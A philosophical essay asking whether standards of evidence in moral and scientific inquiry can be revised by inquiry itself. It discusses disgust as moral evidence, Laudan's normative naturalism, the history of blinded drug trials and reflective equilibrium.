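# Can the standards of evidence in moral inquiry be revised by inquiry itself?

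## What is a standard of evidence in ethics, and what would count as revising one?

People who disagree about a moral question often disagree about what would settle it. One person takes widespread revulsion as a sign that a practice is wrong; another gives revulsion no weight and asks who gets hurt. Each follows a standard of evidence, which is a rule, stated or not, about what counts for or against a claim and how much it counts. An open problem in moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies such rules in ethics, is whether people can change their standards for good reasons, or whether every such change depends on a further standard that does not change. The problem now arises in AI engineering too. In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. Its designers first have to build in a feedback model, which is an assumption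 about how those data relate to what people value. A feedback model that does not match how people produce the data is misspecified, which amounts to a mistake about evidence.

### A case

The physician and ethicist Kass (1998) stated one such standard unusually plainly in the debate over human cloning. After British scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, he wrote in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that "generalized horror and revulsion are prima facie evidence of foulness and violation". Prima facie evidence stands until something defeats it, and Kass put the whole burden of defeating it on the doubters. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them.

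Suppose cloning disgusts Anna, and she takes her disgust as evidence that cloning is wrong. "Cloning is wrong" is a first-order moral judgment, a judgment about what is right, wrong, good or bad. Her rule that disgust counts as evidence is about how one finds such things out. Boghossian (2007) draws the same distinction in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, where a moral standard is a general moral claim and an epistemic standard is a general claim about what justifies belief.

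Some years later Anna reads some psychology. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) gave 90 students 22 short scenarios in which immorality and signs of infection (blood, vomit, faeces, sex) varied separately. The students tended to feel disgust when there were signs of infection, even if the act was morally good, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. Wrongs without such signs rarely disgusted them. The correlation between disgust and judged immorality was 0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a companion study, 400 people each rated one of 40 scenarios. There the correlation was 0.46, but it fell to 0.22 once the researchers controlled for anger. Kayyal and colleagues suspect that people often say "disgusting" when they mean that something angers them or that they dislike it.

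Anna then goes back to Kass's list of horrors that nobody can fully argue against: incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, cannibalism, rape and murder. Every item involves sex, blood or a dead body, so nobody could tell from the list alone whether disgust responds to wrongness or to the risk of infection. She stops giving her disgust any weight. Her reasoning is a debunking argument, an argument that a judgment lacks support because of what caused it.

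### What changed

Anna could have changed her mind about cloning without revising her standard of evidence. She might have met infertile couples and decided that the good cloning could do them outweighed her revulsion, while still counting disgust as evidence against cloning.

Anna might instead have kept the standard and corrected how she applied it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, imagine an inquirer, Oona, who believes that the American economic system is unjust, then notices that she may believe it only because she envies the very rich, and sets the judgment aside. Presumably Oona already held that envy makes a judgment unreliable, and learned only a fact about herself. Anna would be in Oona's position if she had found out that the feeling she called disgust was really anger.

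What she did was a third thing, a revision of the standard itself, and a little notation from Boghossian's discussion helps to show the difference. Write a standard as a general claim of the form

e justifies h if and only if f(e, h),

where e is a piece of evidence, h a hypothesis, and f the relation that has to hold between them. Oona learned something new about her e. Anna changed her f: the relation used to hold between shared disgust at a practice and the hypothesis that the practice is wrong, and now it does not.

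But hardly anyone has an f written out. Anna might always have agreed, if asked, that a feeling counts as evidence only as long as it responds to the wrongness of things. If so, she revised one standard by applying a wider one to new facts. A sceptic about revision can try to redescribe any reasoned change of standards in this way, so it matters a good deal how standards are related to one another.

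### Derived and fundamental standards

A person accepts a derived standard because a more basic standard supports it, and follows a fundamental standard without deriving it from any other. The distinction comes from Boghossian's book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), which Kusch examines at length in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*. Boghossian's example of a fundamental principle is, roughly, that if something looks to be so in suitable conditions, one has prima facie justification for believing it. The corresponding rule for believing that there is a dog in front of you is derived. Boghossian himself defines "fundamental" more strictly, reserving it for principles whose correctness *cannot* be derived from others. The looser definition, which depends on the person, is more useful for questions about revision, because one person may follow a rule without deriving it even if someone else could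 derive it.

It can be hard to tell whether a standard is fundamental or derived. Cardinal Bellarmine, Galileo's opponent, cited Scripture as evidence about the heavens. Boghossian argues that this standard was derived. Bellarmine used his eyes to see whether the sky was cloudy, and it would have been arbitrary to trust eyesight about clouds but Scripture about stars without a reason. Boghossian concludes that Bellarmine must have thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of the Creator, in which case Galileo could have argued with him about that evidence. Kusch finds the history more complicated. Both men accepted the authority of Scripture but disagreed about its scope, and both held that where reason had demonstrated a fact about nature, readers should take a conflicting passage figuratively. Kusch also objects to the picture of standards as a permanent structure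 with independent principles at the bottom, and prefers one in which standards support each other. If he is right, "fundamental" describes how someone relies on a standard at a given time, and the same standard may later depend on others.

Anna's rule could have been of either sort. If she trusted disgust because she thought such widespread feelings must be good detectors of wrongness, her standard was derived, and the psychological findings removed its support. If she trusted it outright, as an expression of wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate (as Kass's own phrasing suggests), it had no support to lose, and we need another explanation of why she was right to give it up. The rule may have conflicted with judgments she trusted more. In principle, a standard can also be self-undermining, meaning that in some circumstances following it requires not following it. For example, "believe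 whatever my grandmother believes about moral evidence" becomes self-undermining if the grandmother concludes that nobody should defer to grandmothers.

### Reasons and mere causes

Leon Kass complained that films, cartoons and jokes had "softened up" the public to the idea of cloning, a kind of change that happens without anyone giving people a reason. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars supplied the standard vocabulary for distinguishing such changes from reasoned ones. In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, Sellars (1956) held that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Changes caused by fashion, fatigue or pressure fall outside that space. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in ice water, imitation vomit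 or room-temperature water, and the ice-water group judged most severely. None of them could sensibly have cited the cold to defend a verdict. This is a single laboratory result about judgments, but a standard could change in the same way, as when tired jurors begin to accept weaker testimony.

Reasoned changes have causes too, so finding a cause does not show that a reason was missing. A better test is what the person would do if her reason turned out to be bad. Boghossian discusses the philosopher Gideon Rosen's proposal that a rule for forming beliefs counts as a rule of evidence for someone when she holds it because it is reliable and is committed to dropping it if she discovers that it is not. Boghossian replies that this asks too much as an account of what it takes to have such a rule, since children weigh evidence without any commitments about their rules. The proposal works better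 as a test of whether a revision is reasoned. By that test, Anna's change is reasoned to the extent that she would reopen it if her grounds turned out to be bad.

They might, if Anna had relied on experiments in which a foul smell made people's moral judgments harsher. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of such experiments in which the average effect was small and, after correction for journals' preference for positive results, not significantly different from zero. Anna would then need to rethink her position. If she relied on the link with infection instead, she can keep her position, but its support is not very strong, because the evidence is correlational and comes from short written scenarios, and the field has not settled the matter. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), researchers may agree only that people use the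 language of disgust about some moral violations and sometimes feel disgust.

### What people offer as moral evidence, and how much it counts

Disgust is one of several candidates for moral evidence. The most widely accepted among philosophers are considered judgments, meaning moral judgments made in conditions thought to favour getting them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out John Rawls's account, on which the judge must be well enough informed, neither frightened nor upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Some people also defend emotions such as anger, guilt and compassion as evidence, because they think these emotions help us notice things a calm person misses. Testimony adds what others have seen and thought. The philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit, for example, revised their theory of disadvantage after interviewing disadvantaged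 people and those who provide services to them. The consequences of living by a rule may also count, since some of its faults appear only after people have followed it for years. Simplicity and explanatory power count in favour of a moral theory much as they do in science, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä list simplicity and fertility among the virtues of a well-ordered set of moral beliefs.

These candidates compete. Rawls's filter keeps out judgments that people make while upset, and Kass pities souls "that have forgotten how to shudder". Nor is it enough to say which sources count, because a standard also covers how much they count. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs the updating of beliefs, gives a way to write that down. In its odds form, for a hypothesis H and evidence E, it reads

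P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence comes in. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the ratio of two likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. For example, if a friend condemns 80% of wrong acts and 20% of permissible ones, her condemnation turns odds of 1 to 2 that an act is wrong into odds of (1/2) × (0.8/0.2) = 2 to 1, or a probability of two thirds.

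The likelihoods express the standard of evidence. Someone who stops treating disgust as evidence sets its likelihood ratio to one, so that disgust no longer changes the odds. Bayes' rule does not supply the 80% and the 20%. The obvious way to get them is calibration, which means checking a source of evidence against cases where one knows the right answer in some other way, as one might check a thermometer in melting ice. To calibrate the friend, one needs some acts already known to be wrong or permissible.

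### The problem of the criterion

Anna needs such a stock too, and the psychologists did not give her one. Kayyal and colleagues compared disgust with what students *judged* immoral. To conclude from this that disgust is a poor sign of what *is* immoral, Anna has to assume that the students were mostly right, for instance in judging that the nurse does nothing wrong by changing the sheets. Nobody will dispute that judgment, but it is still a first-order moral judgment, and she must have evidence for it by some standard.

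We seem to need a standard to pick out true judgments, and true judgments to pick out the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces this difficulty to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and puts it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? Michael DePaul has stated a moral version, in which the questions are which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. For moral evidence, the questions become which moral judgments are true and what distinguishes the true ones.

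Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, saw three responses. A particularist starts from judgments she takes to be true and derives her standards from them. A methodist starts from a standard and uses it to sort the judgments. A sceptic says that each starting point depends on the other, so nobody can start. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question against their rivals, and that even the sceptic merely assumes that no independent starting point exists. He still sided with the particularists, because he thought we do know many things, but he did not claim to have solved the problem. Robert Amico objected, correctly it seems, that this gives no independent reason to prefer particularism.

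The three-way division settles less of Anna's dispute with Kass than one might hope, because both argue from cases. Kass cites incest and cannibalism, Anna cites the nurse, and they disagree about which cases make a fair test. Many philosophers would recommend that both use reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting judgments, principles and background theories until they fit together. The term also refers to the state this process leads to. A background theory is a theory from outside the question at issue that bears on it, such as Anna's psychology of disgust.

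### Three questions

"Can standards of evidence be revised?" combines questions that have different answers. One is whether a person can revise *at least one* standard for a reason. Anna's case makes a yes very plausible, and a derived standard is enough for that answer. A much stronger claim is that *every* standard, including fundamental ones, is open to reasoned revision at some time. A still stronger claim is that a person could revise *all* her standards at once.

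The last two are the ones people confuse. With R(s, t) for "standard s is open to reasoned revision at time t", the claims are

for every s there is a t such that R(s, t), and

there is a t such that for every s, R(s, t).

The first does not entail the second. Sellars accepted something like the first for empirical knowledge but denied the second. He wrote that science is rational because it is a self-correcting enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not *all* at once". The best-known image for this comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. In the version that the New World Encyclopedia's *Otto Neurath* quotes from W. V. O. Quine, sailors rebuild their ship on the open sea, resting on the remaining timbers while they replace a beam. Neurath thought every claim was open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that he allowed scientists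 to cancel even an observation report when it conflicts with theory.

It is hard to deny that anyone revising a standard must rely on some standard while doing so. But it doesn't follow that some standard is beyond revision, because different revisions might rely on different standards. Similarly, a ship can have someone on watch at every hour without any sailor staying awake for the whole voyage. To show that some standard is beyond revision, one would have to name a particular standard that every possible revision relies on. The ban on believing contradictions is an obvious candidate.

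## How have scientific findings changed the standards of scientific evidence?

Science is a good place to look for a standard that every revision relies on, because its standards have changed a great deal and the changes are on record. Scientists today distrust some kinds of evidence that their predecessors accepted and accept others that they ruled out, often citing discoveries as their reason. Much of the philosophical argument about these changes concerns *Science and Values* (1984), in which the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued that scientists can revise their methods, and even their aims, for good reasons.

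### Facts, methods and aims

Laudan wanted a single theory to explain both why scientists agree as much as they do and why they fall into long disputes. Sankey (1996) explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* that Laudan thought earlier philosophers had failed at this because they shared a mistaken picture of justification, which he called the hierarchical model. On this model, two doctors who disagree about a fact, such as whether a drug lowers fevers, can appeal to a method they share, such as comparing treated patients with untreated ones. If they disagree about the method, they can ask which method better serves an aim they share, such as predicting how the next patient will do. Justification therefore runs downwards from aims to methods to factual claims.

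Aims are the top level of the hierarchy, so if one doctor wants successful predictions and the other wants explanations by causes he finds intelligible, they have no higher level to appeal to. *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?* (Lugg, 1986) reports that Laudan found some defenders of the hierarchy presuming that all scientists have the same aims, and others thinking that nobody can resolve a dispute about aims by reasoning. Laudan believed that the history of science contradicted both views. He also thought that each level determines the one below it less fully than the model implies, since several methods may serve one aim, and a method may fail to decide between two theories.

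In Laudan's "reticulated" (net-like) model of justification, facts, methods and aims can each be used to assess the others. Facts can show that a method does not serve its aim, and facts and methods together can show that an aim is out of reach. *Epistemic Values in Science* (Iranzo, 1995) summarises one of Laudan's examples, the demand that theories be intelligible. Followers of Descartes rejected Newton's gravity because they could not understand how one body could act on another at a distance. By the 1740s, Laudan says, they could not convincingly show that action by contact was any easier to understand. No available theory had got rid of every obscure notion, so it became reasonable to stop demanding intelligibility. At any given time, scientists hold some facts, methods or aims fixed while they revise others, much as Neurath's sailors do with the timbers of their ship.

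### Blinding in drug trials

*The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter, uses hypothetical sleeping pills to show how findings changed the standards of evidence in medicine. Researchers give a pill to people with insomnia, see that many sleep better, and accept that it works. Later they realise that diet, exercise and stress affect sleep too, so they add a comparison group that gets nothing. Then they learn about the placebo effect, in which people can improve because they believe they are taking medicine. So they run a blind trial, in which the comparison group gets sugar pills and no patient knows who has which. When researchers find that the people handing out the pills give unintended cues, they make the trial double-blind by keeping those people from knowing as well.

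Simple arithmetic shows that these discoveries change a standard of evidence. Suppose 70% of patients improve on a drug that works, and doctors think that only 20% would improve on a useless one. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, one patient's improvement multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The doctors then discover that 60% of patients improve on anything they believe is medicine. This finding raises the likelihood of improvement on a useless drug from 0.2 to 0.6. The factor drops to 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, so the same improvement is now much weaker evidence that the drug works.

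According to the chapter, a community adopts a new method only if the method follows from theories it accepts together with other methods it already uses. The placebo effect alone implies nothing about how to run a trial. Blinding is a derived standard because it follows from the placebo effect together with a rule such as "credit a drug only with improvement that nothing else in the trial explains". In the story, that rule stays the same from the first comparison group to the double-blind trial.

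Lugg would see this as support for his main objection to Laudan. He argues that facts only constrain the choice of methods, while aims justify it, so Laudan's reticulated model is really a sophisticated version of the hierarchical one. But constraint and justification are hard to separate here, because the argument for blinding needs both the premise that we want to know what the drug itself does and the premise that belief affects recovery.

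Kaptchuk (2011), in *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases*, traces blind testing in medicine to quarrels between orthodox doctors and outsiders. In 1784 a French royal commission under Benjamin Franklin investigated Anton Mesmer's claim to heal by "animal magnetism". The commissioners blindfolded people and sometimes misled them about whether anyone was magnetising them. The subjects felt effects only when they believed they were being magnetised. In 1800 John Haygarth reported that wooden imitations of a fashionable metal healing device did about as much for rheumatism as the device itself. In 1879–80 the Milwaukee Academy of Medicine compared a homeopathic remedy with sugar pills in what would now be called a double-blind trial.

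Doctors had good evidence of the power of expectation for well over a century before they made blinding a general rule for testing their own treatments. *Early use of blind assessment in a homeopathic scientific experiment* explains that the need for blinding was a "non-issue" inside mainstream medicine because mainstream claims did not seem irrational to anyone. This was partly excusable, since doctors were entitled to give their own drugs better prior odds than Mesmer's magnetised trees. But expectation affects the likelihoods, because a hopeful patient may be as likely to improve on a useless pill from a professor as on one from a quack.

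German researchers took up blinding before most others. Between 1911 and 1914 Adolf Bingel gave 937 patients either diphtheria antitoxin or ordinary horse serum, alternating between patients, and only he knew who had received which. The pharmacologist Paul Martini codified such methods in 1932, and Harry Gold of Cornell campaigned for them in the United States. Even so, Kaptchuk finds that blinding remained marginal until medical researchers came to accept random assignment of patients in the second half of the twentieth century.

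The placebo effect entered the history of blinded trials later than textbooks imply. Until the 1940s doctors generally thought of a bread pill as a harmless comfort that did nothing for the disease. In 1955 Henry Beecher of Harvard pooled 15 trials, with 1,082 patients, and reported that placebos had given satisfactory relief to about 35% of them. Reformers used such results to win over colleagues who disliked randomised trials. But Beecher's estimate was flawed, because he had not separated the effect of the placebo from recoveries that would have happened anyway, and he left out the patients who got worse. The case for blinding does not depend on his estimate. It requires only that expectation has some effect on patients or on the people assessing them, and the tests of 1784 had already found such an effect.

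Blinding in turn affected what doctors were trying to find. *Placebo controls and epistemic control in orthodox medicine* (1993) argues that blinding brings an epistemic bias of its own into medicine, since placebos produce real successes that nobody has explained. Once a treatment has to beat a placebo, patients getting better is no longer enough. Researchers adopted blinding to find out what helps, and using it narrowed what they meant by "helps". Laudan's model allows a method to influence an aim in this way, and the example suggests that the influence is not always an improvement.

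### Hypotheses about unobservable things

Laudan's main example is a more fundamental change, though the evidence for it is thinner. On his account, as Iranzo reports it, the dominant view in the late eighteenth century was that science should generalise from observations and should not postulate unobservable things. David Hartley nevertheless explained sensation by tiny vibrations in the nerves, Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by the impact of invisible particles, and Roger Boscovich described matter as made of points of force. When critics objected, the three kept their theories and developed a different method to defend them, now called the hypothetico-deductive method. One proposes a hypothesis about hidden things, deduces what people should observe if it is true, and checks. Later, John Herschel and William Whewell argued that the official empiricist aims conflicted with the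 aims implicit in the theories scientists actually preferred, and they firmly supported postulating unobservables.

Scientists in this story professed the old rule but admired theories that broke it, and none of them discovered that the rule failed by its own standard. The mismatch does not show whether they should have given up the rule or the theories. A strict empiricist could have rejected Le Sage's particles and kept the rule. Iranzo makes the same complaint about Laudan's demand for coherence in general.

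In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) gives a better argument for the change, based on the historical record, which indicates that theories about hidden structure have solved problems more effectively than theories that stick to appearances. But nobody could have compiled that record until people had tried such theories, so Hartley and the others had to break the old standard before anyone could have good evidence against it.

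The dates are also uncertain. *The Laws of Scientific Change* derives the hypothetico-deductive method from the belief that some hidden mechanism produces what we observe. It holds that scientists have accepted this belief, at least tacitly, since the early eighteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with Laudan's account of three men defying a hostile consensus decades later.

Deep changes in the standards of scientific evidence seem to be rare. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, points out that Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about combustion but would have agreed about what counted as evidence. The discovery of X-rays changed laboratory procedures but not how scientists assessed theories. During the shift from Aristotle's physics to Newton's, however, which took about a century and a half, people gradually changed their idea of what valid evidence about nature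 is. Galileo's followers relied on idealisation, measurement and mathematics in ways that Aristotelians thought illegitimate. McMullin suggests that science may have needed only one revolution of that depth to reach roughly its present methods.

### Methods as conditional claims

It may seem odd that a fact could count against a rule, since a rule does not describe anything. Laudan's answer is that rules of method are abbreviations. Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, meaning assumptions they add only to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. Laudan thinks the full rule has a condition: *if* you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses. Behind such a rule stands a claim that following it tends to bring about the end, and does so better than the alternatives. In symbols, the evidence favours method M over a rival N, for someone with aim A, when it indicates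 that

P(A | M) > P(A | N).

Here P(A | M) is the probability of achieving A by following M. The rule about blinding becomes "if you want to know what the drug itself does, keep patients and assessors from knowing who has taken it", and the Mesmer experiments are evidence for it. Laudan called this view normative naturalism. It is naturalistic because it treats the theory of method as an empirical subject like any other, and normative because it still yields rules that scientists should follow.

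But we can estimate these probabilities only if we can tell when A has come about. This is the calibration problem again, and Laudan dealt with it by being selective about aims. In the 1981 paper he called it irrational to aim at true theories, because we do not know how to reach them, would not recognise one if we had it, and cannot tell whether we are getting closer. Predictive success is a safer aim because people can see whether a prediction came true.

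Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, objects that Laudan fails to distinguish goals that nobody can approach from goals that people can approach but never fully reach. Perfect social justice is the second kind, and it would be silly to give it up just because we can't fully reach it. Laudan could answer that we cannot measure our distance from the truth either. That answer would not help a moral inquirer much, since the problem of the criterion leaves her without an agreed measure of success.

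### Worrall's demand for a fixed core

The philosopher John Worrall reviewed *Science and Values* in 1988 and argued that the reticulated model "collapses into relativism". In a passage that Sankey quotes, he wrote, "If no principles of evaluation stay fixed, then there is no objective viewpoint". In that case, we could say that science has progressed by our current standards, but people with other standards could say the opposite, and neither side would be wrong. Worrall concluded that at least some core principles for appraising theories must never change.

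Laudan replied in 1989 that whether methods have stayed the same has no bearing on whether they are justified. Even if people had reasoned in exactly the same way since science began, a relativist could still ask what justifies reasoning that way, and it would be "laughably feeble" to answer that scientists have always done so. If we can show that some methods are better than others, we can justify our present ones even though they differ from those of three centuries ago.

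Worrall replied, also in 1989, that nobody can meet the demand as Laudan states it. Any justification of a standard appeals to something that itself needs justifying, so eventually "we must stop arguing and 'dogmatically' assert certain basic principles of rationality". He thought honest people should admit this, and he still considered the denial of fixed standards the real danger.

Laudan seems right that age does not justify a standard, and he never claimed that scientists could change everything at once. According to Sankey, he claimed that some rather central principles had changed and saw no reason to think any particular one was immune. But Worrall's worry applies even to gradual change. A community's standards could go from {A, B} to {B, C} and then to {C, D}. The community would keep one standard at each step and use it to make the change, yet the first and last sets would have nothing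 in common, so people who held the first might see no progress in the last. Sankey responds that methods can be better or worse justified as means to an end. If later methods demonstrably reach an aim more reliably, later scientists can use them to judge earlier episodes without needing a standpoint outside history.

Thomas Kuhn, whose critics accused him of making scientific change irrational, was closer to Worrall on this point than to Laudan. McMullin quotes him as saying that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness "are permanent attributes of science", provided the list is short and the wording vague. The vagueness makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, since the doctors who saw no need to blind their own trials also cared about accuracy.

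### Laudan's principle (R1)

Laudan had already anticipated the regress. Testing one rule of method seems to require another, which also needs testing. In 1987 he proposed to stop the regress with a principle he labelled (R1). Put simply, if doing *m* has regularly promoted an aim *e*, and doing *n* has not, we should assume that people who want *e* will do better in future by following *m* than *n*. Given evidence that a method has been the most reliable way to achieve an aim, (R1) yields the rule that people with that aim should use that method.

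He gave two reasons for accepting the principle. Philosophers of science of every school arguably assume it, so it can serve as neutral ground between them. It also seems a sound rule for learning from experience: "if (R1) is not sound, no general rule is". Sankey rightly says that the consensus cannot justify (R1), because everybody might be wrong. The consensus is still useful, because arguments about particular methods are unlikely to reach anything more basic. The justification of (R1) therefore depends on the second reason, which amounts to saying that we could not learn from experience at all without some trust in induction (inference from past cases to future ones).

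(R1) plays a similar role to the fixed core that Worrall demanded, since all other methods are judged by it. But Worrall wanted fixed principles for appraising *theories*, and (R1) applies only to methods. A community could follow it and still, over the centuries, replace every rule by which it judges theories. (R1) is also in principle open to revision. Sankey notes that it depends on induction being reliable, which is contingent, so experience could count against it.

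It is harder to say how anyone would act on that. Suppose that scientists who chose their methods by past record kept doing worse than scientists who drew lots. (R1) would then have become self-undermining, but anyone who switched to drawing lots for that reason would be relying on past record, and so using (R1) to give it up.

The historical cases suggest a different weakness in (R1). It needs a track record, and new methods do not have one. Godfrey Guillaumin argues that normative naturalism deals badly with new methodological situations and with cases where a once successful rule stops working as it used to. The commissioners of 1784 had hardly any medical precedent for blindfolding people, but they could reason that a real magnetic force ought to act on people who do not know it is there. That is an inference about causes, and it is less like (R1) than like the rule of crediting a drug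 only with effects that nothing else explains. So even the best example of a reasoned change in scientific standards relied on more than (R1).

One could reply that both rules are ways of learning from experience, and that learning from experience is the part that never changes. This may well be true, but it would give Worrall a fixed principle without much of a methodology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* observes that philosophers of all persuasions would expect past attempts at a goal to help us assess present proposals for reaching it. The principle is common ground, but it leaves most questions about evidence open.

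Sankey concludes that normative naturalism survives. Naturalists do not need unchanging methods, because they can rank methods by how well they work, and this ranking provides the justification that Laudan said relativists were right to ask for. Sankey takes the regress more seriously, and concedes that someone can always ask for a justification of (R1). He replies that a naturalist can refuse to supply a higher kind of justification than the sciences use. That will not convince a determined sceptic, but the regress would threaten Worrall's permanent principles just as much, so it is no reason to prefer them.

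### What about the aims?

(R1) compares methods only for a given aim, so people with strange aims can use it to support strange methods. Cíntora imagines a creationist who thinks science aims mainly to find explanatory theories consistent with a literal reading of the Torah. Discarding any geology that contradicts Genesis would be an excellent method for that aim, and its track record would confirm this. Laudan did require aims to be achievable, to be consistent with one another, and to preserve much of the exemplary work of a successful science. Cíntora argues that the creationist's aim meets every requirement except the last. That requirement depends on a view of what scientific success is, and Laudan relied on standards such as prediction and control, which he thought people accept before doing any philosophy. If his system has a fixed core, it may be the aims of prediction and control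 rather than (R1).

Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, asks a similar question about the rule that scientists should drop unachievable aims. A naturalist cannot say the rule holds a priori. She could say scientists have always followed it, but Laudan himself denied that every abandoned aim was dropped because it was unachievable. The rule also does not seem to be part of what "rational" means, since we do not call people irrational for working towards world peace, even if it is unachievable. Freedman concludes that the rule is one more contingent feature of particular research traditions and may change as they do.

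Laudan's defenders can accept this and give the criteria for judging aims no special status. "Drop unachievable aims" then becomes an ordinary rule of rational inquiry, open to criticism like the rule about blinding. This makes Laudan's model more consistent, because he had rejected hierarchies but then came close to putting one small rule at the top of his own. But different traditions can still end up with different rules about aims, which is Freedman's worry. Where such rules conflict, she argues, there is no overall ranking of the traditions, and a naturalist has to accept that much relativism. She does not find it very troubling. Within a tradition there are still good and bad reasons for changing a method, and a person can still be wrong about what her community's standards support.

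How much relativism this leaves depends on how often traditions lack common ground. Orthodox doctors and homeopaths despised each other's theories, yet Kaptchuk reports that both used blind tests, the doctors to show that unorthodox cures were imaginary and the homeopaths to show that they were real. Both wanted to find out whether a remedy does anything apart from what people believe about it, and that shared aim was enough for them to adopt the same new standard. The creationist and the geologist share no such aim. The closest case among scientists may be the dispute between Aristotelians and Galileans, who in McMullin's view disagreed totally even about how to reach agreement.

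## How does reflective equilibrium open its own criteria to revision?

Scientists who share an aim such as prediction can rank two methods by how well each achieves it. People who reason about ethics have no such agreed measure of success, so they need some other way to improve their standards of evidence. The most popular proposal is reflective equilibrium, but its defenders disagree about whether the method includes adjusting these standards.

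### From Goodman to Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in the early 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference. On his account, we amend a rule if it licenses an inference that we refuse to accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule that we refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

Suppose, though, that a gambler always thinks black is due after a run of reds, and also accepts the rule that runs soon even out. His rule and his inferences fit each other perfectly, but both are wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised this kind of objection in 1980. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, endorse Catherine Elgin's reply that probability theory bears on the rule too. A gambler with good reason to accept probability theory has to give up his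 rule, however well it fits his inferences.

John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, notes that Rawls had the basic idea by about 1950 and probably reached it independently of Goodman. Rawls's considered judgments and principles of justice correspond to Goodman's inferences and rules. Rawls called the judgments we never expect to withdraw "provisional fixed points", and his example was Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. A theory of justice has to fit these judgments to be credible, but any of them can in principle be revised.

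Norman Daniels developed the method further in 1979. In a *narrow* equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In a *wide* equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters like human psychology or personal identity. Daniels used this to explain why some judgments seem fixed even though no rule protects them from revision. "It is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously on another person" is revisable like any other judgment, but it is connected to so many of our other beliefs that, before we could give it up, we might have to change them enough to imagine "persons quite unlike the persons we know".

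Daniels also wanted background theories to have some support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. This conviction leads her to a principle of justice that guarantees everyone a minimum. It is also her only reason for accepting the theory that people are not responsible for their choices, so she counts it twice when she cites that theory in support of the principle. Daniels's independence constraint forbids this. The constraint is itself a standard of evidence, since it limits the support a background theory can add to a principle.

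### The footbridge

Suppose Anna, who gave up treating disgust as evidence, now considers two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In the first, the bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Anna judges that diverting the trolley is permissible but pushing the man is wrong.

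She first tries the principle that one should save the greater number. It fits her judgment about diverting but not her judgment about pushing. She is more confident that pushing is wrong than she is in the principle, so she amends the principle to forbid using a person's body to save others. Her judgments and principle now agree, so she has reached a narrow equilibrium on these two cases.

Then she reads about a 2001 experiment in which Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 2005 that evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors had long killed at close quarters, but nobody could divert a trolley until the last century or two. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been possible. If Anna agrees with him, she should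 give her verdict on pushing much less weight. The amended principle then loses its main support, and she may go back to saving the greater number.

But Anna should examine Singer's argument as well. The brain scans show that emotion is involved in the footbridge case, but not that the emotion is mistaken. To conclude that it is mistaken, Singer needs his claim about what makes no moral difference, which is a first-order moral judgment. The claim seems to satisfy the independence constraint, because a person can accept it without having any view about footbridges. Anna could still answer that she objects to using the man as a tool, and that her emotion may respond to that, whatever its evolutionary origin.

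When Anna amended her principle, she didn't change her standards of evidence. If she accepts Singer's argument, she changes how much weight she gives a whole class of judgments. The philosopher Folke Tersman has described two ways of making this change. Anna could redefine "considered judgment" to exclude emotional reactions of this kind, or she could admit them and overrule them using Singer's theory. Her conclusion about the footbridge might be the same either way, but if she excludes such reactions, they can no longer count against Singer's theory.

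### What the filters take for granted

According to Rawls, a person making a considered judgment must be informed, calm and disinterested, must want to get the answer right, and must be confident of it. Philosophers often call these conditions filters. Applying a filter means assigning a likelihood ratio of one to every judgment that fails it, as Anna did with her disgust.

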